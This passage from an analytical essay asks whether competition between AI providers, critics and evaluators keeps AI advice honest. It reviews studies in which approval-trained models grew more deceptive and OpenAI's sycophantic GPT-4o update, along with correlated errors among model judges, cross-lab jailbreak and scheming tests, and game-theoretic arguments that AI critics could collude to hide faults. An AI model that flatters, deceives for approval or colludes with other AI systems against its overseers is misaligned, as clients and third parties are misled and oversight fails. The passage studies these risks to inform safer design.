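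If one seller always claims that its product is good, the buyer knows that the claim is uninformative. But when the other seller's product is bad, buying from the bluffing seller offers an even chance of a good product and no loss on average, and in the model the buyer does so. The bluffing seller makes a sale 50% of the time, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

The buyer can change this by committing to a purchasing rule before the sellers choose what to say. For example, it could announce that it will buy a product only if it is certain the product is good. Sellers then gain nothing by bluffing, honesty is an equilibrium, and the buyer does as well as with full information. The paper proves that suitable rules exist however likely each combination is. Such rules are hard to keep to, because a buyer following the one in this example must turn down a product that is 90% likely to be good.

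### Whether real markets reach equilibrium

The guarantee applies to providers that have settled into an equilibrium, which can be very hard to find. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved that working out one adviser's best reply to the others is NP-hard even with only two advisers, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP. Finding an equilibrium is hard in a similar sense.

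That is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof by Collina and colleagues doesn't require providers to find their best replies. It uses only one kind of move, a switch to the aligned model, and requires only that no provider can gain by making it. If a provider could still gain up to η from the switch, the same steps give the client at least V − 2ε − η. A roughly settled market will therefore serve the client roughly as well as the theorem guarantees.

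A more serious objection is that a company may be unable to switch to an aligned model. The theorem fits companies that could build one but prefer to push their own products. If a company's model is biased because nobody knows how to align it, the company cannot offer an aligned version, however much it would gain. Sometimes a simpler model is enough, such as one that reports all the relevant facts, and this may be easier to build than one that shares the client's goals. But when the client needs judgement as well as facts, the proof still requires an aligned model.

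The providers' payoffs also matter. In Collina and colleagues' model, providers care about what clients do, whereas many AI companies mainly want more users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier work on competition for users, in which better individual models can leave users worse off overall.

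## When providers compete for approval

A company that competes for users gains when people like its advice, whether or not the advice helps them. The market-alignment theorem doesn't cover this problem because the providers it models gain nothing from a client's approval. When approval brings in revenue, the sixth premise (that winning tracks what the client values) can fail even if nobody intends to deceive.

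### Advice that aims at acceptance

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described two ways to score an adviser. The first uses the actual result of the advice, so the adviser also gains by making the client more likely to follow it. The second uses the result the advice would have if the client followed it.

Suppose an adviser can send the town one of three reports on its footbridge. If the town rejects the report, it builds nothing and gains nothing.

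| Report | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good design, risks stated plainly | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Good design, risks played down | $100,000 | 80% | $80,000 |
| Poor design, flattering letter to the mayor | $40,000 | 95% | $38,000 |

Under the first score, the adviser plays down the risks, because that raises the expected result from $50,000 to $80,000. Under the second, both reports on the good design score $100,000, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the risks. The $100,000 is the adviser's own estimate, and a town that has not heard about the risks cannot question it. The town may therefore not be better off with the first adviser, even though that adviser's report is worth $30,000 more on average.

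Drexler recommended the second score. He also suggested that advisers offer several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice to the client.

An adviser that wants as many customers as possible would send the flattering letter, which is the most likely to be accepted and the least valuable. Drexler warned that competition for demand creates this incentive. He expected the most appealing advice to be harmful in many cases, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. So a developer who knows how to build the better adviser may still lose customers to a rival.

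### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models train on an audience's approval. The name comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Training had three steps:

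1. The model reads a product description, biography or article and writes two messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, say what they think of the messages and choose one.
3. The model trains to produce the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 texts for each task and tested them on another 1,024.

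After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained Llama in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. The figures for Qwen were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misconduct, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training.

| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
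| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78.

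The abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Sales rose 6.3 points in a run where deception rose 5.7%, and 5.9 points in the run where deception rose 14.0%. The paired election figures also come from two different models. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every 1,024. Qwen also misrepresented products more often after training, though its sales barely improved.

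Every prompt told the model to stay true to its source, so such an instruction is not enough to prevent these rises. It may still have made them smaller, but El and Zou did not test this by repeating the training without it.

They also tested the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's, very close to the simulated result. The choices came from 38 people judging pitches for 49 products, so they were not fully independent, and the gain is less certain than the reported significance test suggests. The result is also weak evidence about deception. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, only about one of the 49 would have done so, and most of the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing.

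### What the simulated audience could reward

In training, both messages described the same product, candidate or event, so the audience could only reward the better pitch. A real seller can also win customers by improving the product. The audience did not see the original description, and neither seller could point out a false claim in the other's pitch. The first premise of the case for rivalry is that rivals can expose each other's faults, and this experiment shows what competition does when they cannot. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish fabrications.

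The simulated people were also unusual. They came from a collection of character profiles that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, in relative terms. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. How a model misbehaves therefore seems to depend on its audience.

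Some of the category names are broader than the tests behind them. "Disinformation" means any number missing from the source, so it includes true figures from elsewhere and misses false claims that contain no number. "Populist language" means charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 20 messages for each kind of misconduct, half of which GPT-4o had flagged, and the labels mostly matched. But ten clean messages are far too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, and several of the rates in the table are no higher than that.

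### Why a second platform may not help

Competition can fail even when users judge quality perfectly. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, studied two platforms that recommend things to users and learn from how well each recommendation turns out. Each platform chooses a learning algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Each user then picks the platform that will serve them best.

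With a single user, two platforms are enough to guarantee the best available algorithm, because a platform that offers anything worse loses its only customer. With many users, quality also depends on how much data a platform collects. Suppose there are 100 users and two algorithms, which give each user the following value:

| | With one user | With 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | 6 | 10 |
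| Worse algorithm | 3 | 7 |

If all 100 people use a platform with the worse algorithm, each gets 7. A new platform arrives with the better algorithm but no data. Anyone who moves there alone gets 6, so nobody moves, even though they would all get 10 if they moved together. The first platform keeps everyone and has no reason to improve, so its users are no better off than when it was a monopoly.

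Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any quality between 6 and 10 can be an equilibrium in such a market. Quality cannot fall below 6, because a user would then gain by leaving even if no one else left.

Making the platforms share their data creates a different problem. A platform has to try unfamiliar options to find out whether they are good, and the users who receive them are worse off when they are not. If both platforms see every result, each user would rather join a platform that experiments less and let the other platform's users take the risks. Jagadeesan and colleagues gave examples with one safe and one risky option in which this preference leads both platforms to experiment too little. When both use the same algorithm, users get less than the best possible value in every equilibrium.

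The model assumes that users choose once and never switch. It also applies to AI providers only to the extent that their quality depends on data from their own users. Language models learn from many other sources, so a newcomer may find it easier to compete than the example suggests.

In many cases, the company that serves the user did not build the model. *Market Games for Generative Models* adds this extra layer. Providers build models, platforms each adopt one, and users go to whichever platform suits them best. A platform's payoff rises with the number of its users and with how well it serves them. In one example, the users form two groups of equal size, and each model serves them as follows:

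| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Second group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only the first two models are on the market, each platform adopts a different one. The first group gets 0.90 and the second 0.80, for an average of 0.85. When Model 3 appears, the platform with Model 1 switches to it, which benefits the first group slightly. The other platform now earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 from the second group alone. If it also adopts Model 3, it splits both groups equally with the first platform and earns 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, so it switches too. The second group drops to 0.77, and the average falls slightly to 0.84, even though the new model is better on average than either of the others.

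### Flattery and user ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small test liked it, and the company released it. Because several things changed at once, the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

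Public leaderboards also depend on approval. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rank. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. A provider that wants to climb the leaderboard therefore has some reason to have its model tell people that they behaved well when they did not.

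In another dataset, Community Alignment, the same gap was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Its raters came from five countries and took part in a project on diverse values, while Chatbot Arena's voters picked the answer they liked. Part of the overall preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena is justified, since the gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and depends on how researchers collect the ratings. They measured only agreement, which is one of several ways an answer can appeal to voters without being better.

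A provider can flatter its users more effectively when it knows them. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with results by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one, two flattering ones and the model's default. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most flattering 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy with one of the personas or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Yet the final emails, which another language model graded, did not differ significantly in quality.

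The flattering personas did not score significantly higher than the default on respect, trust or satisfaction. This suggests that people may rate a model lower for becoming more objective, but not higher for flattering more than current models already do. The objective persona's instructions changed its tone as well as its accuracy, and the change in tone may also have lowered its ratings.

### When other people pay

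The sixth premise concerns only what the client values, so it can hold even when other people are harmed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the models work for the seller, the candidate or the influencer. These clients get what they want when a false claim wins over the audience, even though it harms customers and voters.

Flattery can harm both the user and someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The other person in the conflict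 never rates the chatbot, so a company that relies on ratings will not learn of this harm. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so some may have apologised anyway.

Better information for the client does not solve this problem. Suppose one design for the footbridge saves the town $200,000 but adds $500,000 to flood damage in a village downstream. Rival advisers might explain this accurately, and the town could still choose that design. An adviser that recommended a safer, more expensive bridge would lose the contract.

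### Changing what wins

One remedy is to judge advice by its later results, and the study by Naveed and Fain gives this some support. A company that chose a persona by user satisfaction would reject the objective one, but it would have no reason to if it looked at the finished emails. However, results can take years to appear, and an adviser can influence which results count. If its score is the average result of the advice that clients accept, an adviser can raise it by discouraging clients with difficult cases, much as a surgeon can improve a success rate by turning away the sickest patients. Drexler's second score avoids manipulation only if clients' decisions to accept advice are unrelated to how well it will work.

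A company can also ask different people, or ask the same people later. Some of the expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, which suggests that experts can notice flattery that users enjoy, but OpenAI overruled them. It has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement about the same update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, likewise attributes flattery to short-term evaluations. Asking later helps only if users have discovered by then that the advice was bad. If a chatbot wrongly convinces someone that a quarrel was the other person's fault, they may never find out.

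Critics rewarded for exposing false claims would fill a role that was missing from the simulated markets. The evidence for them is indirect, because the critics that helped judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues checked programs and logic puzzles rather than sales pitches. A critic of sales pitches would also need the facts about the product. GPT-4o could flag the silicone claim because El and Zou had given it the original product description, which only the seller might have in a real market. El and Zou suggest using similar checks during training, but warn that no single check will catch every kind of misconduct.

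Liability makes the seller pay for harm to others. If the village downstream could claim its $500,000 from the town, the cheaper bridge would leave the town $300,000 worse off, and advisers competing for the contract would have a reason to mention the flooding. El and Zou think the silicone claim could already be unlawful under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices. They did not test whether the threat of a penalty would make a model more honest.

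The penalty needed to deter deception depends on how often someone discovers it. If a false claim earns a seller an extra $1,000 and only one such claim in 20 is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $20,000. If paid critics exposed half of these claims, a penalty above $2,000 would be enough.

Liability would still not cover much of the harm in these studies, because it is generally legal to give a populist speech or tell users they were right. Providers can set stricter rules. OpenAI's system refused El and Zou's request to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but it allowed the same training for sales and social media. Such rules also have limited reach because anyone can download and train open models, like the two in the main experiment.

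## Errors that rivals share

The fourth premise is that rivals do not share blind spots. A reward gives a critic a reason to look for faults, but it doesn't help the critic see a fault that its training taught it to overlook. If the footbridge's proposer and critic had both learned from the same faulty table of steel strengths, they would share such a blind spot.

Suppose three critics each miss 10% of the faults in the designs they read. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose no critic can detect 5% of the faults, and the critics miss the other 95% independently. To still miss 10% overall, each critic must miss 5/95, or about 5.3%, of the faults that can be detected.

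| Critics | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 5% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second critic is worth having in either case, because it cuts the misses by almost half or more. With invisible faults, the third removes only another quarter of a percentage point. The town can't tell from the verdicts which case applies, because three critics passing a design looks the same in both. If it wrongly assumes that the critics' errors are independent, it will expect 1 fault in 1,000 to get through when the real number is 50.

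### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a short acceptance test, they ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

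The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

The joint failures involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases.

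Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's results on careless development, inadequate testing and the use of classroom programmers. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than the critics' versions for which failure rates had been published. They added that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

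The reply is convincing, but Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. Having three versions vote cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to 40, though it would have fallen to about 1 if the versions had failed independently.

Testing cannot easily show whether versions of a critical system fail independently. If two versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a trillion runs, which is too rare to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

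### The same test with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

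The most common mistake was in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several tools.

When the versions voted in threes, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore removed mistakes made by only one member but left the shared one almost unchanged. None of the accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so any trio with two of them would have had no failures. The experiment covers a single specification, and a different tool might have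 done better on another task.

### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

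Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

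Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the measure will count it as a shared error. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models may choose the same one. But a tempting error harms a client in the same way, whatever the reason the models chose it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

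similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement would be 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

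Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

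Kim and colleagues describe how a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A judge model that shares the proposer's error could therefore reject a correct objection from the critic.

Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, but models still share many errors in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

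### How many opinions a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, whose task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

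All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. That rate is very close to the 5% of invisible faults in the earlier example. But "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people were divided, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion.

Shared errors harm a majority vote more than an adversarial arrangement. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and in an adversarial arrangement that model could act as a critic and show the judge the relevant article of the law. The 98.4% includes lucky guesses, which no critic could defend, so critics could correct fewer errors than that figure suggests.

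### Where the similarity comes from

Training data is the hardest source of similarity for a client to change. Large models learn from much of the same public text, so they can all learn a mistake that is common in it. Many models are also built from the same few open base models and can inherit their blind spots. Distillation can pass mistakes from one company's model to another's, often without the client knowing.

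A shared reward model could have the same effect. If two developers train their models to score well on the same automatic grader, both models will learn to produce whatever that grader wrongly scores highly. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In an analysis they call preliminary, they also found that using a different network architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

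A designer can still reduce shared errors by combining models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of models to check product labels, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing the prompt helped much less than changing the family. If two critics each miss 10% of faults and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss the same fault in a fraction 0.01 + 0.09ρ of cases. With the correlations above, that is 5.8% for critics from the same family and 4.1% for critics from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

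A different kind of evidence may help more than a different model. The town could give its critic another table of steel strengths, or load a sample beam until it breaks. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaces one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal. It reports that accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points when the panel was split four to three, but not at all when at least five judges agreed, because one vote could not change the result. If most of the town's critics share an error, the beam test therefore has to be able to overrule them rather than count as one more vote.

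### A critic from a rival provider

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. They measured the benefit of checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 70% of all answers and 91% of those the critic accepted were right, so the benefit was 21 percentage points.

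Models helped most when they checked answers from other families and least when they checked their own. The benefit fell as the solver and checker became more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family but better at checking answers from other families. This improvement is compatible with the finding that stronger models share more errors, because a stronger checker also finds more errors overall, which can outweigh the additional overlap.

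A critic from a rival provider is therefore a sensible default but a limited remedy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity to exploit among models from 20 providers. The client can test a particular pair by planting known faults, as the CriticGPT researchers did with bugs. If each model misses 10 of 100 planted faults and their errors are independent, they should both miss only about one of the same faults. If they both miss the same six, a second opinion is worth much less than it seems. This test covers only faults that someone thought to plant.

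### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models:

- When users' requests conflicted with the system's instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and clearly better than the others.
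- They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In one scenario, they matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
- On difficult factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.
- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while Opus 4 with reasoning enabled and o4-mini did worse.

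Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4.

The results on factual questions give some support to the fourth premise, because one company's models tended to refuse where the other's tended to invent answers. A client who asked both would at least have seen a warning sign. The companies' tests also differed. Anthropic's covered whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, unusual scenarios that OpenAI considered a useful addition. But OpenAI had built its test of conflicting instructions from attacks that people had found against its own models, so Claude may have done well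 partly because those attacks were poorly suited to it.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had later come close to a deal to test each other's models again. They were also planning a safety standards body with Google, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) described the body's purpose as testing advanced models before deployment.

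A competitor may be a biased tester. It can win customers by exaggerating a rival's faults, but it may also go easy on a rival that will test its models in return, even without agreeing to. Published tests on public models limit exaggeration because other people can repeat them. In 2025 each company reported results that favoured the other. Those results are evidence against exaggeration, but they would also be expected if the two companies were going easy on each other.

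The company under test can also control the tester's access. Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access over its terms of use, though both companies said the decision was unrelated to the tests.

Outside evaluators avoid some of these conflicts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it tests and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) nevertheless reported doubts about the science of such evaluations and the evaluators' independence. Rivals and outside evaluators could also check each other. For example, an outside evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests each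 company ran on the other and add some of its own, which would help expose exaggerated findings and tests that were too easy.

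## Collusion between rivals

The fifth premise is that the rivals do not act together against the client. If the footbridge's critic passes a weak beam because it learned from a faulty table of steel strengths, it has made a shared error. If it detects the weakness but doesn't report it because it expects the proposer to do the same for it on the next job, it is colluding. In both cases the town gets a report that doesn't mention the problem, but correcting the table would prevent only the shared error, not the collusion.

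Rivals can collude without communicating. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high because each expects the others to respond to any price cut by cutting their own prices.

### When silence pays

Suppose ten critics have noticed the weak beam, and each reports it with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, the chance is 70%, the same as for a single critic. If they are two copies each of five models that decide independently of one another, they count as five critics, and the chance is 16.8%.

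Adding critics also makes silence less worthwhile. Suppose a critic earns one point for reporting the beam, but would earn *s* points only if every critic stayed silent and the design passed. It expects each of the others to stay silent 70% of the time. With one other critic, silence is the better choice only if 0.7 × *s* is more than 1, so *s* must be above about 1.4. With nine others, 0.7⁹ × *s* must be more than 1, so *s* must be above about 25.

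But if each critic is certain that the others will keep quiet, any *s* above 1 is enough, regardless of the number of critics. Much of the argument about collusion is about how sure very capable systems could become of one another.

### Drexler's conditions

In a section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that developers can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems. He allowed that any of them might be deceptive, but assumed that developers control what information each one receives, both in training and in use. He then listed conditions that help or disrupt collusion, and matched them with ordinary design choices:

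| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | Any one critic can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different tasks |
| Decisions | Repeated, visible to all | Single, mostly unseen | A fixed model without memory treats each problem afresh |
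| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Patchy | Each system gets only what its task requires |

The last column is central to his argument. Even a town that had never thought about collusion would want several designs and reviewers, and would have no reason to tell a reviewer about its other projects. Drexler concluded that adding more untrustworthy systems can make the whole safer. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds that free communication between the systems helps them collude, and that restricting them to a few channels disrupts collusion.

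The list comes from elementary game theory, and Drexler did not work out how many of its conditions a client needs. Some arrangements in this field meet few of them. A debate, for example, has only two players, who answer each other over several rounds and are often copies of the same model.

### Why capable rivals might cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that very capable systems would reason their way to cooperating with each other whatever payoffs humans set. If 20 systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, he expects them to find a way to cooperate. He also expects them to leave people out of the agreement, because people cannot predict such systems well enough to make a conditional deal with them.

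AI systems could collude without sharing a goal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, one AI designs a machine and another checks the design, and each has a different hidden goal. The designer could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it benefits from approving. Yudkowsky concedes that two systems with exactly opposite goals might find no deal that benefits both, but he doubts that current training methods can set goals that precisely.

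In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, illustrated the worry with a small game. Each day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it earns 1 point and the thief loses 2. Since stopping a thief always pays, it seems that nobody should steal, but the agents have several ways around this:

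- If they can make binding commitments, each can promise to stop the other only if the other stops it. Both then steal.
- If they cannot commit but meet every day, each can tolerate the other's thefts for as long as the other does the same.
- If they meet only once, they may still succeed by observing or predicting each other's reasoning.

A designer who blocks one of these routes still has to worry about the others.

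Game theorists have shown that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two players both submit it, neither gains by submitting anything else, because the other's program would then stop cooperating. But any small difference between the programs prevents cooperation. A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. The 1% keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

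These results support Yudkowsky's argument in principle, but they concern short programs that are easy to run and inspect. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network this way, and whether a superintelligent system could is part of the dispute.

A reader's comment on *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* illustrates the risk of collusion with an analogy rather than decision theory. The leader of a developing country tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The nations see through the scheme because they communicate better with each other than with the leader.

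### Copies and linked choices

Copies may be able to cooperate without a promise, a second meeting or any communication. Suppose two copies of a model review each other's work and each finds a fault. Each can report the fault or keep quiet, and the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the numbers that Conitzer and Oesterheld use:

| Payoff to one copy | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
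|---|---|---|
| It keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |
| It reports | 4 | 1 |

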